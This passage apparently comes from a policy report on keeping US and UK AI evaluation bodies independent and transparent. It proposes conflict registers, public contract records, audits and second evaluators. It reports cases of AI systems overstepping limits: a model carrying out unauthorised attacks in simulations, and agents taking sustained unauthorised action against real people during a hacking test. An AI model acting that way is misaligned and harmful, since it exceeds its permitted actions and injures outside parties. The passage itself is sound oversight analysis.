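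A determined official could still keep a result secret under this rule, because the government can classify information. But the list would include the evaluation, marked as withheld on security grounds, and a committee with security clearance could ask to see it. Congress could also see from the list that reports had stopped, and would no longer have to learn it from a newspaper.

The rule might also reduce the center's access to models. A developer that knows a bad result will become public may give the center less time with its model or refuse access altogether, which is a serious risk when agreements are voluntary. The risk seems manageable, since several developers have continued to work with UK AISI even though it publishes unflattering findings. On September 28, 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often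 than the company's earlier models.

### Conflict registers and open contracts

The body could keep a conflict register that lists, for each evaluation, which developers had paid the outside evaluator in the past two years, who had provided free computing, and whether any staff member had recused themselves. For a body with 25 employees and a few dozen evaluations a year, maintaining the register might take one person a few days a month. Listing the share of the evaluator's income that came from each developer would be more useful than names alone, because a firm that gets 2% of its income from a developer is in a very different position from one that gets 40%.

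The register should not include everyone's private finances. Most US officials below the senior ranks file confidential financial forms, and making these public could drive away recruits whom the center already struggles to pay. It would be enough to state that an ethics officer had reviewed the team and to give the number of people excluded. A register only reveals conflicts, so someone must still decide whether a 40% share is too much.

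Public contract records would help outsiders spot conflicts that a register misses, such as a supplier that keeps winning work without competition. Britain is well ahead in publishing these records, though DSIT published the award for its evaluation fund almost a year late. In the United States, the larger gap is in records of unpaid agreements. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A law requiring NIST to publish each agreement within 30 days, with model details redacted, would make it harder to withdraw such information quietly.

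### Audits and second evaluators

Outside auditors could check the unpublished parts of the work. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, could compare the center's internal list of evaluations with its published reports and ask who had withheld the unpublished ones. The National Audit Office could do the same for UK AISI. Both would need staff with security clearance and some knowledge of AI testing. An audit every year or two would come too late to stop a particular report from being withheld, but officials might be more careful about giving informal orders if they expected an auditor to read their emails.

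An accident at UK AISI shows why an outside view is useful. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed this in 2026, described changes to its security on October 1, and on October 23 published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. This was unusually open, but UK AISI was investigating its own test, so it had a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own precautions. Anthropic would have had the opposite reason, whereas an independent investigator could have judged both the model's behaviour and the precautions.

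The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June executive order for letting the NSA director both help set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and AI specialists, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on money from the developers they would assess.

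The proposal deals well with conflicts involving developers, but less well with those inside the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose the assessors who check its own agency. The NSA also sponsors one of the centers that FAS suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A center sponsored by the Energy Department would be a better choice, and it could report to Congress as well as to the NSA.

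For unclassified tests, a second evaluator need not cost much. Running each of the 100 programs once more would cost about $2,600 in computing at the prices assumed earlier, plus about a week of an engineer's time. The original evaluator would have to hand over the programs, which increases the risk of a leak, so repeating the tests would make sense only for results that could lead to a major decision.

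A foreign partner gives some protection against suppressed results as well as errors. UK AISI and the US center both published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Once both had the results, neither government could have hidden them alone. A similar agreement for American models would be more valuable but harder to get, because the US government and the developer would both have to accept that a British agency could publish results they disliked. UK AISI already publishes results from its own tests of American models, and for now its reports are the best public check on what the US center does not publish.
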